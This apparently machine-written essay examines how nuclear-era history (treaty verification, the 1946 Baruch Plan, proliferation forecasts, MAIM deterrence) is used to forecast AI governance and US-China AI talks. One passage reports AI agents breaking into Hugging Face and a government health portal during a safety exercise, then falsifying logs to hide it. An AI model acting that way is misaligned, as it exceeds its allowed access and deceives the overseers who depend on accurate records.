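# Forecasting AI governance from the history of earlier technologies

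## How a past technology becomes a forecast about AI

Since 1945, governments have had to decide whether and how to control nuclear fission, biological weapons, gene splicing, encryption and the internet, with very uneven results. People who want to predict what rules will apply to artificial intelligence (AI), or how far its dangerous capabilities will spread, often reason from one of these histories.

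In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) used the record of verification in nuclear treaties to assess whether states could verify, or check, each other's compliance with a treaty on AI. Baker concluded that certain preparations would reduce the foreseeable difficulties for AI to a level that states had already managed in the nuclear case.

To make a full forecast of this kind, a forecaster chooses an earlier case, matches its features to those of AI, identifies what happened, adjusts for the differences, and assigns a probability and a date to the result. Baker explains most of these steps explicitly, which makes his report convenient to analyze.

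### One forecast, step by step

The source case is the earlier technology or event from which a forecaster reasons, here the verification of nuclear treaties. Baker chose it because most experience with verification comes from nuclear treaties, including over fifty years of international monitoring and more than a dozen agreements with verification requirements. The target is the situation the forecaster wants to predict. Baker's target is a treaty on training AI models, limited to training that needs thousands of specialised chips. Nuclear technology and AI are both dual-use, meaning they have civilian uses as well as military or harmful ones, so inspectors in either field have to deal with companies as well as governments.

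Most of the argument lies in the mapping, the claim that particular features of the source case correspond to features of the target. Baker's mapping is based on compute, meaning specialised chips and the calculation done on them. Because chips are physical things kept in buildings, a data centre can be compared to a nuclear facility, and an inventory of chips to an inventory of nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, through accounting and inspection measures called safeguards. Baker then addresses the likely objections one at a time. He answers the objection that states would refuse to disclose where their data centres are by pointing out that nearly all of them agreed to disclose the sites of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even agreed to share the locations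 of their nuclear weapon bases. He treats cost and the lack of legal precedent in the same way.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also starts from nuclear verification but reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It emphasizes that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can validate independently, and argues that no comparable method exists for detecting in advance that an AI system will do harm. This is compatible with Baker's position, since Baker would have inspectors examine chips, while the later paper is concerned with judging what a model will do. Which kind of verification a treaty needs depends on what it forbids.

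Baker calls a difficulty "manageable" if states adopted some nuclear verification system that faced a similar or greater difficulty, and the system worked. One success is enough to meet this standard, so it can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. To estimate how often, a forecaster needs a reference class, which is the set of past cases the forecaster considers similar enough to count, and a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred within that set. A reference class for AI treaties would have to include the agreements that states failed to reach as well as the ones they signed, and the choice of cases can bias the result.

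The next step is to correct for differences between the past technology and AI. Baker names one that weakens his argument. States treat AI security as a fairly low priority, so they would probably accept less expense and intrusion than they did for nuclear weapons, although he thinks this could change as the risks become more pressing. The "certain preparations" are also a correction. Someone would have to develop ways to inspect chips at an acceptable cost without exposing the data on them, and states would have to set up a limited verification system that they could later extend. If neither happens, Baker's conclusion doesn't apply.

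Corrections can also go wrong when the forecaster misunderstands the earlier technology. One example concerns distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell a technology's forbidden use from its permitted one. Critics of the nuclear comparison often say that a hard line separates peaceful from dangerous uses of nuclear technology and that AI has no such line. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, disputes this account of nuclear history in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. She points out that most crises over nuclear proliferation (the spread of the weapons to more states) centered on disagreement about where the line was, and that diplomats, lawyers and engineers had to negotiate it. If she is right, a forecaster who marks AI down heavily for lacking a clear line is overestimating how much the two technologies differ.

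Baker's summary puts neither a probability nor a date on its conclusion. Nor does he claim to predict that a treaty will exist; he describes verification as one obstacle among several. Getting from his finding to a forecast that somebody could later score takes some multiplication:

P(working treaty by 2035) = P(states agree on rules) × P(preparations are ready, if they agree) × P(verification works, if both hold)

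With invented figures of 20, 50 and 80 percent, the product is 8 percent. Raising the last figure to 100 percent increases the product only to 10 percent. The nuclear record that Baker studied bears mainly on that last figure, so even with a very good analogy about verification, the forecast would depend on two figures from other sources.

Dates are just as hard to transfer to AI. Röhrlich notes that it took over a decade after the Second World War to build the first international nuclear authority, the IAEA, which dates from 1957. A forecaster who wants to predict when AI will get a comparable body could match 1945 to the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, which gives 2034. But the forecaster could equally count from 1953, when President Eisenhower proposed the agency, and match that to May 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the IAEA as a precedent before the US Senate. That gives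 2027. Matching the discovery of fission in 1938 to the launch of ChatGPT gives 2041. The nuclear dates are undisputed, so the fourteen-year range comes entirely from the choice of which events to match.

### Forecasts about rules and forecasts about spread

Baker's forecast concerns a regulatory outcome. Such forecasts predict whether anyone will agree on rules, how late, how strict the rules will be, and whether the people subject to them will obey. In the United States, these questions were far from settled in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, cited a White House accord that encouraged companies to admit outside evaluators, and steps towards an incident hotline with China. His proposal for legislation was an early outline with five principles, including compulsory risk assessment and speed limits on AI systems that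 improve themselves. A forecaster could ask whether Congress will enact each principle, by what year, and how much it will be weakened.

Proliferation outcomes concern who gets a capability and how soon. The mapping matters even more for these outcomes because two things in AI could play the role of uranium. One is compute, which is expensive and comes from a concentrated supply chain. The other is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy can run. Some developers publish their weights, producing open-weight models that anyone can download. A forecaster who matches uranium to chips will expect slow spread that governments can hinder at a few choke points, while one who matches it to weights will expect a single theft or release to put the capability everywhere. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* takes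 the second view, arguing that nuclear technology depends on finite, geographically concentrated raw materials, whereas people can copy technical knowledge indefinitely and companies have a commercial motive to make trained models widely available.

The rules on a technology don't always determine how widely it spreads. Governments could agree on strict limits for large data centres while copies of last year's models circulate freely. A capability could also stay with three or four firms for years because it is expensive, even with no rule in place. A forecast that "AI will go the way of nuclear weapons" is therefore incomplete until its author says whether it is about rules or spread.

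*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Which of them is a good model for governing AI depends, in Vermeer's view, on what AI turns out to be like. If it poses serious risks of broad harm, needs large resources and depends on physical assets that someone can monitor, an international structure like the one for nuclear technology may suit it. If the risks are minimal, the internet is the better model. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, Vermeer suggests following the governance of genetic engineering and advises caution about copying that of encryption.

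Vermeer's conclusions depend on which kind of AI will exist, and predicting that is most of the forecasting. They also describe the arrangement that would suit a technology, which may not be the one it gets. They become predictions only if we also assume that governments tend to choose suitable arrangements.

### How common the practice is

The Institute for Law & AI's *Advanced AI governance*, a survey of research, lists deriving indirect guidance from history among the established lines of work in AI governance. In 2023, Matthijs Maas collected 55 comparisons for AI in the same institute's *AI is Like…*. He sorted them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what people use it for, or what its side effects are, and noted what each one emphasises to policymakers. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons presents it as a "critical strategic asset" and emphasises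 geopolitics, races between states and global proliferation. Comparing it to electricity presents it as a generally enabling technology and emphasises its use across sectors and who gains and loses.

Maas also writes that an analogy cannot, in a sense, be wrong, only more or less suitable for a given purpose. That is fair when the analogy is a way of talking about AI, but when someone uses it to forecast whether a treaty will exist by 2035, it can be wrong.

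Gibbons (2026) writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the nuclear comparison has "won out" over the others, and she considers its influence on policy largely unfortunate. She quotes the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which in 2024 recommended to Congress "a Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who in February 2025 called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Company heads talk in similar terms. In June 2026, Amodei (2026) recalled in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he and others had expected AI to reshape policy "in the same way that nuclear weapons reshaped geopolitics".

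These statements differ in what they predict. When Altman cited the IAEA in 2023, he implied something about which institutions are feasible. Wright's phrase is a call to mobilise and predicts very little. Amodei's comparison, which he pairs with the industrial revolution, is a forecast of the size of the change but not its direction, so a person could accept it completely and still not know whether AI will be strictly regulated or not regulated at all.

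### What else people use the nuclear comparison for

The fullest account of how researchers use the nuclear analogy is a review by the political scientist Sophia Hatz, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). Hatz searched two citation databases, a preprint archive and the open web for English-language work that combined "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "atoms for peace". She screened titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up reference lists. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. Forty-three works remained after she excluded those that engaged too superficially with a nuclear case or theory, made no explicit recommendations, or argued only for extending existing international law to particular AI applications.

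The filter excluded works without recommendations, so her 43 works are a sample of advice and leave out even careful pure forecasts. Most of the authors also thought the nuclear case was worth a paper, so it isn't surprising that they found something useful in it.

Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas. Some study the early development of a transformative technology, such as the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep fission research secret before the bomb existed. Others deal with international security and strategy. A large group, including Baker's report, looks for models for international institutions and agreements. The rest concern domestic safety regulation and draw on the oversight of nuclear power stations, including its liability rules. Hatz finds this last group the most confident that existing frameworks will apply to AI with some adaptation. She also notes that early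 papers focused on the 1940s and later ones on the treaties and inspections of subsequent decades, and she worries that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can publish.

Critics say that AI and nuclear weapons are too different to compare. Their best-known objection is that AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, is a general-purpose technology, which people use across most of the economy, as they do electricity. Hatz accepts the differences but replies with her main finding, that in much of the literature researchers aren't trying to transfer policies. Instead, they take vocabulary, warnings and licence to discuss bold options from the nuclear case.

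A concept borrowed from an earlier technology can be useful even when that technology differs greatly from AI. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors adapted "mutual assured destruction", the doctrine that neither superpower would strike first because both would perish, into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which rivals deter one another from a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage the AI infrastructure behind it. Even someone who doubts that this situation will arise can use the nuclear concept to say exactly where the two cases differ. Even less resemblance is needed when history is used only to show that a bold policy can be discussed. Statesmen in the 1940s seriously considered handing dangerous nuclear activities to an international body, which is enough to make a similar proposal for AI worth discussing, though it does not make adoption likely.

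A forecast based on a past technology assumes that a feature which produced a certain result then will produce it again with AI. For example, a forecaster might argue that scarce chips will slow the spread of AI because scarce material slowed the spread of the bomb. If the capability can spread as a file of weights, AI lacks the feature that slowed the bomb, and the nuclear record gives no reason to expect the same result. Hatz reports that even Girish Sastry and his co-authors, who favour controlling compute, concede that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. She also reports a complaint by historians of the period that there is only one nuclear age to learn from, so a forecaster can't check which features mattered by comparing it with another.

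Warnings are harder to classify than Hatz allows. Some draw on differences between AI and the earlier technology, as when scholars conclude that an exact copy of the IAEA would fail because software is much harder to monitor than nuclear material. But she also counts Toby Ord's argument from the Manhattan Project as a warning, and that argument relies on a similarity. Ord argues that because Soviet spies got the project's secrets out, an AI project with security as good as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas at a similar rate, and rival teams would stay close behind. He offers this as a reason not to postpone safety research until the last moment. It is also a proliferation forecast, and it holds only if the ideas behind advanced AI are about as easy to steal and use as the design of a bomb.

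## The failed plan for international control of atomic energy

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs if an international authority took over the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry everywhere. The Soviet Union refused the terms, and the authority never came into being. People who forecast the chances of a strong AI treaty often start with this offer, because no other great power has formally offered anything so close to what supporters of the boldest AI treaties want.

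### The plan and its collapse

The plan came from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which the US State Department published in March 1946. The report, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer helped write, concluded that inspection alone would fail. A reactor that makes power also makes plutonium, so an inspector visiting a national plant would have to guess what its owners meant to do with the plutonium. The report instead proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant capable of producing bomb material, and license only the safer work to individual countries. Any government running its own plutonium plant would then be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not have to determine the plant's purpose.

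President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, and Baruch changed it. In the version he presented on 14 June 1946, violators would face certain punishment, and permanent members of the Security Council could not use their vetoes to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and forgo a bomb while the Americans still had theirs.

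Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, and work out how to check compliance afterwards. He also insisted on keeping the veto. Each side's plan required the other to take the first risk. In December the commission approved the American version by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan couldn't work without Soviet cooperation. The forum post *you need to know about the baruch plan* says any real chance of international control ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. The United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952.

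### A shock opens a window

In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a study of this period, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe found that radical schemes can win broad support when people face an existentially dangerous technology, but that the support "can be tenuous and cynical". For example, a government may back a plan because it expects its rival to refuse. According to Hatz's summary of their explanation, the bomb's spectacular impact and the sense of international crisis led people to seriously consider proposals that would normally have looked naive or extreme.

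The shift in American policy between 1944 and 1946 gives some support to the idea that a shock can make governments more willing to pursue international control. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt, without success, to consider it before the bomb was ready. Two years later a similar plan was official American policy. Hiroshima came in between, but so did the end of the war and the founding of the United Nations, which may also have contributed to the change.

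Baruch spoke ten months after Hiroshima, which suggests a way to turn the argument into a prediction about AI: within about a year of an event that badly frightens the leading governments, at least one of them will formally propose a scheme it would have dismissed before, and support will fade if the talks drag on. This is hard to test because "badly" is vague. If no such proposal follows an AI disaster, a defender of the theory can always say that the disaster was too small. To make the prediction testable, a forecaster has to decide beforehand what would count as a shock, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

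Zaidi and Dafoe also blame secrecy, which they argue can severely damage deliberation inside governments and undermine the trust that cooperation needs. In August 1946, while the commission was still debating, Truman signed a law that stopped the sharing of atomic information even with Britain, America's wartime partner. The corresponding prediction for AI is that cooperation will stall where it requires one side to reveal what its systems can do. That prediction is easier to check than the claim about shocks, because negotiators usually complain in public when the other side won't share information.

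### Rivals refuse to lock in a lead

In a 2025 RAND analysis that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues say the Soviet Union refused the plan because it saw the terms as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance. They infer that a rival can't be expected to find an AI agreement fair if the agreement locks in one nation's technological advantage. By that reasoning, Beijing would reject an American proposal to freeze the size of AI training runs while American companies were ahead and export controls kept the best chips out of China.

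The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, is a counterexample. It also locks in a lead, because it recognises five nuclear-weapon states and everyone else who joins promises not to become one. Most countries joined anyway. Boudreaux and colleagues, who use this counterexample themselves, argue that the NPT became possible only once the two superpowers could each destroy the other, and so had a common interest in keeping the weapons from anyone else.

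The countries that accepted an inferior position in the NPT mostly had little prospect of catching up, or had an ally's protection. China and France, which already had bombs and would have kept them under the treaty, still stayed out until 1992. So a narrower prediction is that unequal terms are most likely to sink an agreement when the side that's behind thinks it can close the gap. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations describes China as being in this position, behind the United States but close enough to believe it can catch up.

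The claim about mutual vulnerability implies a second prediction, that no binding multilateral limits on AI will come before the major powers share an understanding of what "AI stability" means and see a benefit in collective restraint. But the Soviet Union had the bomb by 1949, nineteen years before the NPT. Even if real mutual vulnerability came only with the long-range missiles of the late 1950s, the treaty still took about another decade. Something else had to happen too, perhaps the fright of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 or China's first test in 1964. Mutual vulnerability may have been necessary, but a forecaster who treats it as sufficient will expect a treaty much too early.

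### Does AI already have its own mutual vulnerability?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the AI powers are already vulnerable to one another. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which the threatened sabotage ranges from covert cyberattacks on a training run to physical strikes on data centres. Combined with the argument about the NPT, their view supports an optimistic forecast. If agreement follows mutual vulnerability, and the AI powers are vulnerable now, they needn't wait for an AI equivalent of the 1949 Soviet atomic test.

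Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable. MAIM requires a state to act before its rival gains a decisive advantage. The state therefore needs to know how close the rival's project is to that point, which the project's own engineers may not know. Its attacks must also delay the project by more than a few weeks.

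In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller considers how a state could avert attacks on its projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks at or above human level. It could harden and hide its facilities, which would make the sabotage in MAIM less effective. It could also threaten retaliation, but that threat is weak because a covert attack is hard to attribute. This difficulty makes states' vulnerability under MAIM more believable, since a saboteur might escape punishment, but it also makes the result less stable, since states that can't deter sabotage might suffer a lot of it. Baum and colleagues (2022), whom Hatz also reviews, hope for nearly the opposite of MAIM, a peace in which credible threats of retaliation protect essential AI infrastructure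 from attack.

James Fearon, in the same collection, argues that AGI won't give any state a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared nuclear opponent's forces, or a perfect defence against them. If he's right, a country that loses the AI race still can't be safely invaded, and it has less reason to risk a war by bombing data centres. Mueller would reply that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thinks its deterrent is about to fail may attack anyway.

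In the 1940s, the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years, and it didn't attack the Soviet programme to keep its monopoly. Later preventive attacks, such as Israel's 1981 air strike on an Iraqi reactor, hit much weaker countries. This history is a small piece of evidence against the prediction that great powers will sabotage each other's AI projects, although computer sabotage is cheaper and easier to deny than an air raid.

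MAIM is also hard to test. If it works, nobody makes a bid for dominance, but we'd see the same thing if nobody had wanted to make one. We can still score its claim that AI projects are vulnerable to rivals, by checking whether a government openly threatens a rival's AI projects or investigators trace serious damage at a data centre to a rival state.

### Would any plan have failed under Stalin?

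All these inferences depend on why the plan failed. If Stalin would have rejected any plan, then better terms, less secrecy or more time wouldn't have changed the result, and the episode is better evidence about Stalin's government than about powerful technologies.

There is a strong case that Stalin would have rejected international control, but he wasn't the only obstacle. He made his own bomb project an urgent priority in August 1945, before the United States had made any offer, and spies were supplying him with American designs. International managers and inspectors moving freely around the Soviet Union would have threatened a state that depended on keeping foreigners out and its weaknesses hidden. Soviet resistance to inspection continued after his death in 1953. The test ban of 1963 left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections, and American inspectors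 gained regular access to Soviet missile sites only under a treaty signed in 1987. The lasting obstacle may have been the Soviet system, or the reluctance of any great power to let a rival look inside, and these explanations would have different implications for AI.

It is also unclear whether the United States would have gone through with the bargain. The Senate would have had to ratify a treaty ending the country's atomic monopoly, after months of spy scandals had hardened opinion against the Soviet Union. Because the Soviet Union refused the plan, American politicians never had to decide. Baruch had added the veto clause before the plan reached the commission, so nobody found out how the Soviet Union would have answered the original version.

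*Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, instead takes the failure to show that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when it would be in humanity's interest. It contrasts the plan with the SALT agreements of the 1970s, in which the superpowers capped some of their weapons without handing them to anyone. All of these explanations fit 1946 equally well, since each predicts the failure that occurred, but they lead to different forecasts when applied to AI.

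| Main reason for the failure in 1946 | What it implies for an AI agreement |
|---|---|
| Stalin would have refused any plan | The episode says little; study the current Chinese and American leaderships |
| The terms locked in an American lead | Chances improve if the leader gives something up early |
| States won't surrender sovereignty | Limits on national projects can succeed where an international owner would fail |
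| Secrecy destroyed trust | Chances improve if both sides disclose capabilities and accidents |

One case isn't enough to decide between these rows, but it shows that a proposal for international ownership can become a great power's official policy, win ten of twelve votes and still fail.

A wider set of cases is a better basis for estimating the probability of an AI treaty than the 1946 plan alone. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* reports no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. This makes an AI treaty look less likely whichever explanation of the 1946 failure is correct, at least if governments come to see advanced AI as a weapon without a substitute. The paper still returns to an international monopoly as an alternative, because it finds problems with both non-proliferation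 and verified restrictions. This is consistent with its historical finding, which describes what states have done and doesn't rule out recommending something new.

### The shock of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models took part during a safety exercise and tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The incidents were alarming, but they did far less damage than the bombing of Hiroshima, and a forecaster who defined a shock as an event with mass casualties wouldn't count them.

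About ten weeks later the presidents of the United States and China agreed to open a channel for communicating about such incidents. The White House announced it on 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, along with a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reports that before the summit Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the two sides were discussing uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the announcement followed weeks of growing calls from people in technology and politics for stricter rules. The July incidents probably helped, but they weren't the only possible cause. The two governments had reached a smaller agreement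 in November 2024 without a comparable shock, when President Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The September agreement was modest. Baruch's plan would have transferred mines and factories to an international owner, whereas the channel doesn't require anyone to stop doing anything. Arab 48 notes that the White House document didn't specify how the channel would work, who would run it or which incidents would require its use. A closer precedent than 1946 is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Both powers were vulnerable, and after that frightening near miss they set up a better way to talk but kept their weapons. A forecaster who had picked that episode would have come closer to predicting the events of September 2026, although that's easy to see afterwards.

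The prediction is about governments, and by late November 2026 neither government had publicly proposed anything on the scale of the 1946 proposals. Private proposals are a poor test of whether a window opened, because *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contained the full text of a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) eight months before the Hugging Face attack. A single legislator's proposal doesn't settle the question either. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in November 2026 Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

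Trump's own position seemed to shift. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails. On 20 November, after meeting Xi again in Shenzhen, he said the two would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, which KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes as a new move for him. He did not say what they would contain or when anyone would negotiate them. That same week, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. On this evidence, Zaidi and Dafoe were right to expect policymaking to look more like muddling through than grand strategy.

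Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions, but a forecaster shouldn't count this as arms control yet. Bessent's claim doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but named no limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

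### Secrecy, leads and vulnerability in the new dialogue

The incident channel will be an early test of the prediction about secrecy. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that make companies report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for telling the other side. He expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. This is difficult because an honest account of how an agent broke out of a test also describes what the agent can do. Ding (2024), as summarised by Hatz, found the same tension in American nuclear safety cooperation. Sharing safety methods for complex technologies took close technical work and a lot of trust, since each side risked exposing secrets.

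Nobody has tested the prediction about locked-in leads, because Washington hasn't offered Beijing a freeze. But the conditions for Beijing to refuse one are all present. In the same weeks as the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened access to advanced chips through overseas data centres, and Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their advantage. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he told an audience in New York that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. McGuire thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

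Mutual vulnerability between the American and Chinese governments looks different from what either Boudreaux and colleagues or the MAIM argument suggests. The public descriptions of their dialogue concern runaway agents, non-state attackers and misunderstandings between the two systems. They don't mention either government threatening to sabotage the other's data centres. To the extent that the two governments are cooperating, they seem to be doing so because a third party or an accident could hurt them both. Such vulnerability doesn't require parity, so it could support an agreement sooner than the nuclear precedent suggests. But it gives less reason to accept limits on the race itself, since each government can fear accidents and still want to be ahead.

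### The exchange due in November

The September agreement also included a dated forecast. The next exchange would take place "by November 2026" according to the White House text and "in November 2026" according to the Chinese text, both as quoted by ChinaTechNews. According to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, the two governments had held their first AI dialogue in September, under Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, and confirmed the next one for 27 November. Preparations were under way within the existing trade talks. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month.

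It is still unclear whether the meeting took place, and a scorer also has to decide what would count. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, which could count as the next exchange on a generous reading of the American wording. A stricter reading requires a separate session of the dialogue, which is what UDN's date refers to. The stricter reading is better, because a forecast is hardly worth making if any conversation between the presidents would satisfy it.

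Even a meeting held on schedule would be weak evidence that a treaty is likely, because the UN commission kept meeting for years after the Baruch Plan no longer had a chance. The meeting's agenda would be more informative. Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, wants them to discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. If the governments agreed on such requirements, the dialogue would for the first time restrict what an AI company may do.

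## Predictions of nuclear spread and what happened

In the decades after the plan for international control failed, American officials and scholars repeatedly predicted who would build the next bomb, and when. Their forecasts usually included a date or a number of countries, so they are unusually easy to check.

Most of the forecasts in the table below come from *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009), written for the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. The guess by General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, comes from War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, which also reports that President Truman thought the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement. The "national estimates" are National Intelligence Estimates, the joint judgements of the US intelligence agencies.

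| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Groves, about 1945 | Soviet bomb in 20 years | Soviet test in August 1949 |
| US intelligence, 1946 | Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953 | August 1949 |
| US intelligence, August 1949 | Soviet bomb in mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | Soviet test five days after the report |
| National estimate, 1957 | Canada, France and Sweden could build bombs within ten years; China was further off | France tested in 1960 and China in 1964; Canada and Sweden never built one |
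| National estimate, 1960 | China could test between 1962 and 1964; West Germany could have a bomb in 6–8 years, Sweden in 7–8 | China tested in October 1964; the other two never built one |
| National Planning Association, 1960 | Twelve countries could build bombs within five years | France and China did; India followed later |
| Defense Secretary McNamara, February 1963 | Eight new nuclear powers possible within a decade | China and Israel |
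| President Kennedy, March 1963 | 15 to 25 nuclear states in the 1970s | Seven or eight by the end of 1979 |
| National estimate, 1966 | Only India could go nuclear in the next several years | India tested in 1974; Israel probably had bombs by 1967 |
| Leonard Beaton, 1966 | Eight more nuclear states between 1975 and 1985, possibly 32 in all by 1995 | Seven or eight in 1995, leaving out Soviet weapons on their way back to Russia |
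| CIA, 1975 | Ten more countries had the potential and the incentive | South Africa and Pakistan built bombs |

Ten states have built nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union were first, followed by Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Israel also built them but has never admitted to having them. India set off a device in 1974, and South Africa secretly built six bombs, which it dismantled around 1990. Pakistan tested in 1998. North Korea, which the CIA had left off its 1975 list, tested in 2006.

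### Too late, then too many

The Soviet Union became the second country to test a nuclear weapon, and it did so sooner than American intelligence expected. Five days before the test, analysts thought the most likely date was almost four years away. Yusuf finds that most later forecasts exaggerated how far and how fast nuclear weapons would spread, and that independent experts exaggerated more than the intelligence agencies did.

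The later record has exceptions. In 1957 analysts thought China would need major foreign help to get even one weapon within ten years, but it tested one seven years later. In 1960 they predicted the date correctly, but in 1962 they pushed it back by as much as several years because Soviet aid to China was declining. They also expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium. India tested later than American analysts had first predicted, then declared itself a nuclear power in 1998, when almost nobody expected it to. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on American intelligence failures, describes overestimates of some weapons programmes and underestimates of others.

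Analysts could err in both directions by giving too much weight to a country's technical capability and too little to its motive. They tended to underrate governments that badly wanted a bomb, such as Stalin's and Mao's, and to overrate those that merely could have built one, such as Canada's and Sweden's. This mistake doesn't explain every error. Nobody doubted the Soviet Union's motive in 1957, when American analysts predicted that it would have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had only four by then.

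### How bad was the record?

Yusuf read declassified American estimates and the English-language writing of independent experts, and described how the predictions changed. He left out Soviet and Chinese forecasts, and he didn't score the predictions he read, many of which would be hard to score. If an analyst writes in 1957 that Sweden "could" build a bomb within ten years and Sweden chooses not to, the analyst may still have been right about what Sweden could do.

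Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, examined judgements in the American estimates from 1957 to 1966 about whether particular countries were seeking nuclear weapons or would do so. Miller set aside about a fifth of them because words like "could" and "might" made them untestable. A judgement counted as correct if the analysts gave better than even odds and the event happened within the period they named, or if they gave worse than even odds and it didn't. Of the roughly 200 judgements scored, close to 80 percent were correct.

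The analysts' accuracy rose sharply during the period that average covers. According to Miller's online appendix, they were right 39 percent of the time in 1957 and 92 percent of the time in 1960. When they expressed certainty, they were right 43 percent of the time in 1957 and 1958 and 94 percent of the time from 1960 to 1966.

Miller concludes that the analysts learned from their early failures. He considers other explanations, including the Corona spy satellites, which the United States introduced in 1959. But Corona was used mostly to watch programmes such as China's, India's and Israel's, while much of the analysts' improvement was in their judgements about American allies. They had wrongly suspected Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany at least twice each in the 1950s, and judged all seven significantly more accurately in the 1960s.

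The 80 percent figure is somewhat less impressive than it sounds, because the judgements aren't independent. West Germany, Japan and India account for 58 of them, and an analyst who understood West Germany in 1960 could be right about it again in each later estimate. Still, Miller's results make it hard to argue that forecasters of nuclear spread exaggerated throughout. The most alarming public forecasts, Kennedy's and Beaton's, came after the classified ones had improved, so someone who relied on newspapers and books in the mid-1960s would have been worse informed than someone with access to the classified estimates. Experts' longer-range forecasts from 1988 and 1997 provide a separate test, which Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues later analysed in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

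### Counting capability and neglecting motive

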